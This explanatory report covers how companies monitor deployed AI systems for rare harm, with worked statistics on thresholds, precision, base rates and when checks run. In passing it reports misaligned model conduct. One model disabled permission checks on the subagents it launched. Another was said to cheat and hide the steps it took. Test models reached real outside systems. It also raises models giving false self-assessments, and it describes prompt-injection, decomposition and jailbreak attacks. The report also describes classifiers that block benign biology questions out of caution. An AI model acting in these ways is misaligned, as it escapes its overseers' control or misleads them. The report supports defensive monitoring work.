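# Detecting rare harmful behaviour in deployed AI systems in real time

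## What it means to monitor a deployed AI system for rare harm

Companies that offer AI systems to the public run monitors, which are automated systems that read the AI system's interactions and score them for possible harm, so that the company can stop the harmful ones or at least find them afterwards. Nearly all interactions are harmless, such as requests for help with homework, recipes, computer code or emails. In a very small share, a user gets help with a crime, or the AI system does something that nobody permitted. Monitoring a deployed system, meaning one already in use, differs from laboratory testing mainly in how rare the harmful interactions are. Researchers can fill a test with as many attacks as they like, whereas live traffic contains only a few attacks among an enormous number of ordinary requests.

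A widely used AI system handles too many conversations for people to read them all. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google's Gemini app had reached a billion monthly users by August, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, though monthly and weekly counts are not comparable. If each ChatGPT user held only one conversation a week, the service would still handle about 2,000 every second. If one in 100,000 of those conversations did serious harm (a made-up rate), monitors would need to find 12,000 harmful conversations among 1.2 billion each week.

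### One conversation, from request to review

Suppose a man with a week-old account asks a chatbot to write a text message that looks as if it came from a regional bank. The message should tell customers that the bank has frozen their cards and ask them to confirm their details through a link. He says he trains bank staff to recognise fraud. The chatbot's language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, writes the message.

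A monitor reads the exchange and scores it 8 on a scale from 1 (plainly harmless) to 10 (plainly harmful). The company has set the threshold, the lowest score that counts as suspicious, at 7, so the monitor flags the exchange. The flag is only a mark on a record, and the man doesn't notice it. The company's software then sends the flag to a member of the safety staff. A flag sent to someone whose job is to act on it is called an alert.

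The reviewer reads on. After the bank message, the man asked how to send 5,000 texts from changing phone numbers and how to make a web form forward card numbers to a private email address, neither of which is needed for staff training. She suspends the account and sends the conversation to the team that trains the monitor, as a confirmed example of fraud. If he had instead asked for slides and a quiz, she would have closed the case as a false alarm, even though the first message and its score of 8 would have been the same.

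Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a system roughly like this. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, telling the model to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a short record of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, what priority it should have for human review, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Users do not see these records, according to Business Today, and the system has run since June on a large portion of Claude's traffic.

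Other monitors differ from this one in their details. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reduces the differences to three choices: which part of the conversation the monitor sees, at which messages it gives a score, and how it calculates the score. If σ(t) is the score at message t and θ is the threshold, the monitor first flags the conversation at the earliest scored message where σ(t) ≥ θ. Scoring relies on a written policy about what counts as harm, which is always incomplete because nobody can list every harmful intention in advance. Pramod and colleagues think benchmark results therefore probably overstate how much safety a monitor gives in the real world.

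### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model

In the example, the man used the model as a tool to do wrong. Such misuse takes many forms. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* summarises a report on activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence operations, the misuse of biology and work on conventional weapons. They also include distillation, in which somebody extracts one model's abilities to build them into another.

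Some misuse is easy to recognise. *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that Anthropic compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Other cases need judgement. One request in the threat report was for help with a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways relevant to how it spreads and evades immunity. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company was worried partly because the application suggested civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute.

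Misbehaviour by the model is harm that no user asked for. It matters most with agents, language models that run in a loop and use tools such as a web browser or an email account, because they can act as well as write. TVN24, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model too often departed from its instructions, tended to cheat and did not always disclose the steps it had taken.

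*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation for those two models, mentions that Mythos 5.1 occasionally launched subagents (helper agents that work on part of a task) with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic reported such lesser failures in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and said that the model was trying to finish the user's task and not pursuing a goal of its own. The company's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a monitor would be most likely to miss a model that deceived people well over a long period.

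The most serious cases can be far rarer. Claude models gained access to real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for more such cases. The search was a small cascade, in which a check that uses little compute screens everything and one that uses more examines what the first flags. The first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is about one in 120 million, but the transcripts came from tests, training and internal logs, so the ratio doesn't estimate how often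 such incidents happen in public use.

A company can respond to misuse by suspending the user's account, while a misbehaving model needs retraining or tighter permissions. The same pipeline can still detect both, because both leave traces in the same record of messages and tool calls. It can store that record, score it, apply a threshold and queue the result for review. The monitor has to look for different things in each case, and the alerts have to go to different teams.

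Pramod and colleagues go further and argue that a monitor should judge what the agent does, wherever the danger comes from. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if the user had given it. They compared monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful transcript above a harmless one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on decomposition and 0.99 on injection, while those that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on injection.

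This supports a shared pipeline, but in both attacks the harm starts with a person, and none of the transcripts includes an agent that acts against its user unprompted. Pramod and colleagues note that researchers in AI control, a field that treats the model itself as the possible adversary, also monitor the agent's actions.

Self-assessment, in which Claude judges a conversation it has just had, is harder to use for both purposes. It is a sensible way to look for fraudsters, though Anthropic concedes that it can miss people who deliberately try to evade it. But a model that has just deceived its user may well give a false assessment too, so a company looking for misbehaviour by the model has good reason to have a different model judge the conversation.

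### Two meanings of "state"

Monitors also differ in the evidence they use. A pattern-based monitor checks the visible text or actions in an interaction. It can use fixed rules, a trained classifier (a program that has learned to sort inputs from labelled examples) or another language model. The term "state-based monitoring" has two unrelated meanings.

An internal-state monitor checks a language model's condition at a given moment by reading its activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it works and that determine the next word. The most common type is the activation probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a very lightweight monitor for agents that needs no second language model in memory. It stores one list of numbers (4,096 for the model Qwen3-8B), multiplies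 each by the matching number in the model's activations, and adds up the results to get its reading.

State can also mean a memory of what happened earlier. A history-based monitor keeps a record across messages, sessions or accounts and judges the accumulated evidence. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that attackers can spread an operation over many requests so that each looks harmless alone. In one operation against roughly 50 organisations, the attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of a history-based monitor, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to business customers. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it opens a "Safety Case", and the customer's security staff read the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic.

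In the example of the man and his bank message, an internal-state monitor would read the activations while the model wrote the message. A history-based monitor would connect the message to his later questions about bulk messages and card numbers, and perhaps to a second account making the same requests. A company could use both, for instance by saving the readings of an activation probe in an account's history.

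### Blocking a response and flagging it

A company must also decide what to do when a score is high. Blocking means withholding, stopping or replacing a response. Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, has separate classifiers for this purpose. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told of the switch, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

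Flagging marks an interaction for later review without changing the response. According to Business Today, self-assessment only flags, and Anthropic relies on other, real-time safeguards to block. Anthropic's 2025 report on the ASL-3 standard, a stricter level of protection for its more capable models, also separates the two, listing "Real-time Classifier Guards" and "Offline Monitoring" as different safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the same distinction for the company's internal use of its models, with asynchronous monitoring, which runs separately from the work it checks, under one heading and blocking interventions under another.

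Mistakes affect different people in different ways. If the software blocks a harmless question, the user immediately loses the answer. If it only flags the question, the user probably never finds out, but a reviewer may spend time on the case, and the company may keep the conversation for investigation. The consequences of missing real harm also vary. Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can recall data once an agent has sent it to a thief, so a flag that arrives afterwards can at best limit the damage.

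### Recall, precision and the threshold

Whether a monitor blocks or flags interactions, it can err by missing harmful ones or by picking out harmless ones. Suppose a monitor scores 100 conversations, again with a threshold of 7, and careful readers then determine which were harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

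Prevalence, also known as the base rate, is the share of all interactions that are harmful (10 out of 100, or 10%). Recall is the share of harmful interactions that the monitor flags (8 out of 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that the monitor flags (9 out of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct (8 out of 17, or 47%). The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, the false-positive rate is 10%, but 53% of flags (9 out of 17) are wrong because there are many more harmless interactions than harmful ones.

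The company can move the threshold without changing the monitor. The same 100 conversations, with the same scores, might then come out as follows.

| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 10) | Harmless flagged (of 90) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 27 | 100% | 30% | 27% |
| 7 | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 1% | 83% |

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 catches the last two harmful conversations but adds 18 false alarms. Raising it to 9 removes eight of the nine false alarms but misses three harmful conversations that a threshold of 7 catches, including that of the man with the bank message, which scored 8. Only a monitor that better separates harmful from harmless conversations can catch more of the harmful ones while raising fewer false alarms.

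The right point on this scale depends on how much harm a miss would do. Anthropic's *Fable safeguards jailbreak framework* describes a "safety margin", a band of benign and low-risk requests that the classifiers block out of caution, which the company made wider for Fable 5 than for its other models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and accepted many false positives because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the filters sent the question to a weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer.

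Recall measured on a live system depends on how conversations were labelled harmful. Zhang and colleagues report that on Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones. The harmful conversations in this calculation are those that a stronger classifier had flagged, so a harmful conversation that both systems failed to flag does not count as a miss. True recall could therefore be lower, but nobody has the true labels for millions of live conversations.

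Precision falls as harmful conversations become rarer, because it depends on both columns of the two-by-two table. Recall and the false-positive rate each depend on a single column, so they need not change. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a false-positive rate below 10% and avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision with recall. Harm is far more common in their benchmark, as in the table, than in live traffic.

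## Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

A monitor that seldom flags harmless conversations can still be wrong about almost everything it flags. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall flags 900 of these. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its 100,890 flags are correct. A reviewer reading the flagged conversations in random order would read about 112 for each harmful one.

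### Calculating precision

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem for working out how likely a cause is once its effect has appeared. Here the effect is a flag. The share of all conversations that are both harmful and flagged is recall × prevalence. The share that are both harmless and flagged is the false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Together they make up all the flags, so precision is the harmful share divided by the sum:

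precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

In the example, the share of all conversations that are harmful and flagged is 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009, and the share that are harmless and flagged is 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.009999, which gives a precision of 0.9%. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, the monitor flags about 1,000 harmless conversations and precision rises to roughly 47%.

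Writing the formula as odds makes it easier to see which number matters most:

correct flags per false flag = (recall / false-positive rate) × (prevalence / (1 − prevalence))

A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one. But there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so the monitor raises about 111 false flags for every correct one. A flag still raises the chance that a conversation is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. Perfect recall would improve the odds that a flag is correct by only a ninth, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would improve them a hundredfold. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate must be about recall × prevalence, which here is 0.009%.

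When harmful events are rare, a monitor that misses more of them can be the better choice because it raises fewer false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, estimates how such checkers would perform if 2% of references were bad. GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. Two DeepSeek models that flagged references more readily caught at least 89% of the bad ones, but their precision would be below 3%.

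### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before modern chatbots existed. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) examines intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for signs of a break-in. It starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

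He then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Intrusions therefore account for 20 records in a million, or 0.002%. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At the same false-positive rate but a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% of alarms would be correct. At 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of the alarms could be real.

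Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting it. He concluded that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

The formula holds for any detector that gives a yes or no answer, including AI monitors. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI makes the same comparison with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. Whether the conclusion is as bleak for AI traffic depends on the numbers in the formula. Axelsson assumed his prevalence figure, which he admitted was subjective and needed to be measured.

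Axelsson's doubts about test data also apply to AI monitoring. In the largest evaluation of the time, which Lincoln Labs conducted for the American defence agency DARPA, detectors caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were new to them, but their false-positive rates didn't rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. An AI company that tests a monitor on a fixed collection of harmless prompts similarly risks underestimating false positives, because its users will keep making requests that the collection doesn't contain.

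His assumption that a single security officer would read every alarm, and soon stop trusting them, applies less well to AI companies. They can have another monitor check the flags before any person sees them, so low precision at an early stage need not ruin the whole system. Intrusion-detection researchers also looked for ways to manage false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal, and Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, want analysts to study false positives as closely as real attacks.

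### How rare harm is in chatbot conversations

Some measured figures now exist. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of warning sign in ChatGPT conversations.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

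The suicide figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs. All six figures describe the user's state, so conversations in which ChatGPT also answers badly must be rarer.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and larger study, covering 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. It measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some conversations, for example, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theory of persecution. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as making harm more likely, not as harm in itself.

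These figures are between 5 and about 170 times Axelsson's 0.002%, which makes a monitor's task easier than the one he described, though still hard. At a prevalence of 0.07%, a monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have a precision of 39%. But neither company's figures cover fraud, hacking or weapons development, which could be far rarer. Comparable data from other companies are scarce. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), Google had not released a corresponding share for Gemini by May 2026, so the framework uses ChatGPT's figures as a stand-in for all chatbots.

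Other problems are common. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates roughly one in five real health conversations from four countries in the Global South as high-risk. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations, about 3% to 4% of Perplexity conversations and 11% to 13% of Grok conversations contain toxic language. The next table gives the precision of a monitor with 90% recall across this range of rates.

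| Prevalence | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

A monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate for both can therefore work well for dangerous health advice and be nearly useless for terrorism. Prevalence also varies by subject within one service. Sharma and colleagues found much more disempowerment potential in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones, so a larger share of the same monitor's flags would probably be correct in those conversations. A company could set a lower threshold for those subjects.

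Tests of monitors for AI agents tend to assume that harm is common. *StepShield* (2026) reports on a language-model judge that caught 95.4% of rogue agents with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. In its test set, 8.1% of the agents were rogue, a base rate *StepShield* calls realistic, which gives a precision of about 60%. If 1 in 10,000 agent sessions were rogue, only about 1 in 590 of the judge's flags would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an agent's unethical action before it happens, also assumes a rate of about 8%. It bases this figure on the rate of malicious user requests and acknowledges that agents' own misbehaviour may not be equally common. Even at this rate, no model it tests catches at least 75% of the bad cases with a precision of at least 70%.

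False positives can also inflate published estimates of how common a rare event is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) covers the use of language models to label content and estimate how much of it breaks the rules. The share the labeller marks as harmful is recall × true prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence). With a true prevalence of 0.01%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the labeller would report 0.109%, nearly eleven times the true figure, because false positives add far more to the estimate than missed cases remove.

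Researchers can correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which subtracts the false-positive rate from the reported share and divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. In the example, this gives exactly 0.01%. But if they estimated the false-positive rate at 0.11% when it was really 0.10%, the corrected prevalence would be slightly below zero. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures these rare conversations can change its figures considerably.

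A crude monitor's raw flags can be even less accurate. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of people who abuse or try to coerce chatbots, used word lists as one of its detectors. The researchers audited the hate speech list, found that only 1.3% of its flags were correct, and treated its results as noise.

### How errors grow with the length of a conversation

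A false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows what the monitor judges as one case, which may be a message, a conversation or a week of a user's activity. Suppose a monitor judges each message separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and the company counts a conversation as flagged if the monitor flags any message in it. If the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 50 messages passes with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1%, so the monitor wrongly flags about 4.9% of such conversations.

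An agent's session of 500 messages would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. To keep the false-flag rate for a 50-message conversation at 0.1%, the company would need a rate of about 0.002% per message. Recall can also grow with length, because a fraudster who makes ten incriminating requests gives the monitor ten chances to detect the fraud, but extra length doesn't help when only one message reveals the harm.

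In practice the errors are not independent. A novelist plotting a fictional poisoning may send thirty messages that all look suspicious, while someone asking about tax returns sends none. In the extreme case, the monitor wrongly flags either every message in a conversation or none, and the share of conversations with a false flag stays at 0.1%. Whatever the pattern of dependence, that share cannot exceed 5%, which is 50 × 0.1%. Dependence does not change the average number of false flags, which is one for every twenty 50-message conversations, but it concentrates them on fewer people.

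Correlated errors also make repeated flags weaker evidence. If errors were independent, a second flag in the same conversation would make harm far more likely, but it adds very little when the same harmless topic triggered both flags. Errors can also repeat across conversations, because a monitor that misjudges a text makes the same mistake every time someone pastes it. In the study of mistreatment of chatbots, 37.4% of flagged messages were exact copies of earlier flagged ones. One jailbreak template, a stock text that users paste in to get a model to break its rules, accounted for 191 flags.

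Prevalence also depends on the unit being counted. OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania are 0.01% of messages but 0.07% of weekly users. Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis problem" and admitted that he had partly sidestepped it by treating every ten log records as one event. Anyone who combines a false-positive rate per message with a prevalence per user will calculate a precision that applies to neither messages nor users.

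### Why common measures of quality mislead

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor judges correctly, is a poor measure for rare harm. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. The monitor from the beginning of this section, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, is only 99.0% accurate, but it finds 900 harmful conversations that the other program misses.

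The F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), does not count the harmless cases that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged. This avoids the problem with accuracy, but the score still depends on prevalence because precision does. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.9% and an F1 score of 0.94. On live traffic, its F1 score would be 0.018.

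AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Unlike F1, AUC does not depend on prevalence. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) with showing this difference between precision-based and ROC-based summaries. However, AUC gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, and nearly all of them are far too high to use.

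Two invented monitors show how badly the area under the ROC curve (AUC) can mislead. Monitor A's curve reaches 60% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, then runs straight to the top right corner, where the monitor flags everything. Monitor B's curve rises in a straight line from zero to 95% recall at a false-positive rate of 5%, then runs straight to the same corner. B has an AUC of 0.95 and A only 0.80. But if the company can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.01%, A finds 600 of the 1,000 harmful conversations among 10 million, and B finds about two.

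Researchers therefore often fix a low false-positive rate and compare recall at that rate. Pramod and colleagues reason that a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic, so it should measure how much harm a monitor catches within that limit. The limit has to take into account how rare the harmful behaviour is. Their limit of 10% would allow a million false flags in 10 million conversations, and the 1% that Zhang and colleagues used for Anthropic's self-assessment would still allow 100,000.

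Recall at a fixed false-positive rate also lets a company apply a benchmark's comparison of monitors to its own service. *HALLMARK* points out that prevalence changes every monitor's precision but not their order, because the order depends on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. The comparison holds only if the harmful and harmless cases in the benchmark resemble those on the live service.

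### How many harmless cases a test needs

To measure a very low false-positive rate, a company needs a very large number of harmless test cases. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. By this "rule of three", if a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless cases, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n.

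Showing that a false alarm rate is below 1% therefore requires 300 harmless cases without a false alarm. A limit of 0.01%, which gave roughly 47% precision in the opening example, requires 30,000, and Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000. If the monitor raises one false alarm, the factor of 3 rises to about 4.7, and the test for 0.01% requires about 47,000 cases. A monitor whose true rate is exactly 0.01% would raise an average of three false alarms in 30,000 cases, so it would nearly always fail a test that allows none, and only a monitor with a much lower rate would pass reliably.

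In a smaller test, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, evaluated Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that platforms with young users can call to screen messages. The test covered six kinds of harm, from romance scams to bullying. It used 2,332 cases, all written by language models, in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. The harmless cases were deliberately difficult, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud, or a copy of a scam message without its harmful elements. The vendor engaged a company to commission and pay for the study, though Tuzhykov says the vendor had no editorial control.

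The service scored very well on the usual measures for the English cases, half of which were harmful. Accuracy ranged from 92% to 96%, F1 from 0.92 to 0.96 and AUC from 0.95 to 1.00. In the gambling category, the service missed 14.4% of the harmful cases despite an AUC of 1.00. Its scores separated harmful from harmless messages completely, but its rule for turning a score into a recommended action let some harmful messages through. AUC cannot reveal this kind of failure because it doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

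Tuzhykov then calculated precision for a platform where 1% of messages are harmful, a hundred times the rate in the opening example. The service had made false positives in three categories. Its false-positive rate was 4.3% for social engineering and 1.7% for both bullying and the recruitment of money mules (people who move stolen money through their accounts). Only 18% to 36% of its flags in these categories would be correct.

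In the other three categories the service flagged no harmless cases, so its measured precision was 100%. But each category contained only 115 to 118 harmless English cases. Tuzhykov calculated that the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%, in which case only about one flag in five would be correct. For 115 cases, the rule of three gives a smaller upper limit of about 2.6%, or roughly one correct flag in four. Tuzhykov's limit is higher because it comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. Both figures are upper limits, and the service's actual rate could be close to zero.

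An observed false-alarm rate of 0% may not hold when the test is repeated. When Tuzhykov sent the same cases through the same version again, the service flagged one harmless romance message, which raised the observed rate in that category from 0% to 0.8%. His intervals probably also understate the uncertainty somewhat, because the cases were not fully independent. He built some of the harmless ones from harmful ones and generated others in batches.

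The choice of harmless cases matters as much as their number. Across all languages, the service wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless messages that closely copied a harmful one and 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same subject. It flagged none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated everyday messages. It also wrongly flagged whole conversations more often (3.1%) than single messages (1.0%). Tuzhykov thinks his figures overstate the false-alarm rate for most platforms, because ordinary traffic contains far fewer near-copies of scams than the test did, but understate it for platforms where people talk mainly about money, dating or games. Finding no false flags in 358 easy cases only rules out rates above about 0.8%, so 10 million harmless conversations could still produce about 84,000 false flags.

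He therefore advises platforms to measure the false-positive rate on their own traffic. This is easier because harmful conversations are rare, so a random sample of live conversations is almost entirely harmless. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 contains about three harmful conversations. To count the monitor's false positives, reviewers need to read only the conversations it flags.

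## How early a monitor can act: during a response, after it, or after the session

A monitor can check an interaction when the request arrives, while the model writes its response, once the response is complete, before an agent carries out an action, or after the session. An earlier check can prevent more harm but has less evidence. In the example of the man and his bank message, a check on the request would have found only a plausible exercise for bank staff. By the end of the session, the record also contained his questions about mass texting and card numbers, but he already had the message.

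| When the check runs | Harm it can still prevent | Delay for the user |
|---|---|---|
| On the request | All of it | The response cannot start until the check ends |
| On each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes it | Whatever would have followed the stopping point | Little or none if the monitor keeps up with the model |
| At the end of the turn, before the user sees the response | The whole response | The user waits for the full response and then for the check |
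| At the end of the turn, after the user has seen the response | Later turns | None |
| Before an agent's action takes effect | That action and those after it | Each checked action waits |
| After the session | Later sessions | None |

### From the request to the end of the session

A monitor can check the request before the model writes anything, but the request doesn't reliably predict the response. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that models refuse many harmful requests, while a jailbreak or a subtle rewording can still produce a harmful response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer, after several paragraphs, becomes instructions for making a chemical. With an agent, the harmful instruction may be in a web page that the agent opens long after the check.

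ForeSight reads the model's activations just after the first token and predicts whether the finished response will be harmful. Wang and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks with two models, comparing it with other early predictors and with monitors that had read the first ten tokens. It had the best F1 score in nine of the ten comparisons. However, when they trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73 to 52 out of 100, which means much of what it had learned was specific to one set of prompts.

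Forecasts made later in a response are also uncertain. For the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Ant Group took 500 requests, each with the harmless opening of a response, and had a model complete every response eight times. About 2% of completions turned harmful in the group with the lowest monitor scores at the end of the opening, compared with 43% in the group with the highest. The score helps predict harm, but a company that stopped every response in the highest group would stop more harmless completions than harmful ones.

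A monitor that runs at the end of a turn can judge the complete response. The company must either show the text as the model writes it, and perhaps withdraw it after the user has read it, or hold it back until the check ends. If the company holds back a 500-token response from a model that writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits ten seconds for the first word, plus the time for the check.

For an agent, the important time to check an action is after the agent chooses it and before the software carries it out, because the company often can't reverse it afterwards. A check at this point also uses better evidence than a forecast, because the monitor can examine the exact command and its target. Each check pauses the task, so two-second checks on 40 actions add 80 seconds. A company could reduce this delay by checking only actions that are hard to undo.

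A check after the session can't prevent anything that happened in it, but it can use the whole record and a slow, expensive model. The company can still suspend the account, warn victims or retrain the monitor. Checking this late works much better for fraud that takes weeks to prepare than for a single dangerous answer.

### Stopping a response part-way

A streaming monitor scores each new token for harm, based on the prompt and the response so far, and marks the token as harmful if the score reaches a threshold θ. The simplest rule stops the response at the first marked token, so one wrongly marked token is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

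Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, proposed a more tolerant rule, which they call Delay-k. The monitor counts the marked tokens and stops the response when the count reaches k. If c(j) is the score of token j, the response stops at the first token i for which

number of tokens j ≤ i with c(j) ≥ θ is at least k

The marked tokens don't have to be next to each other. In the paper's example, k is 2 and the monitor marks the words "look" and "filthy", so the response ends at "filthy".

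A larger k reduces false alarms but misses more harm. When Li, Sheng and colleagues raised k, precision on their test data rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, where needless interruptions annoy people.

About 44% of the responses in their data are harmful, far more than in live traffic. The implied false-positive rate fell from roughly 15% to roughly 1.5%. If only 1 response in 10,000 were harmful, about 1 in 160 stops would be correct, even at the largest k.

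The count never resets to zero, so a fixed k becomes stricter as responses get longer. If a monitor wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless tokens, independently of one another, and k is 3, it stops about 0.1% of harmless 200-token responses and about 32% of harmless 2,000-token responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a family of streaming monitors from the Qwen team, avoids this by requiring two marked tokens in a row. With the same error rate, that rule would stop about 0.2% of harmless 2,000-token responses. Real errors tend to cluster on the same phrase, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

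Rules that require a run of marked tokens can miss very short answers. HaloGuard 2.0, a small open monitor, therefore stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or if two in a row score at least 0.70. Its multilingual version requires three in a row, so it can't flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

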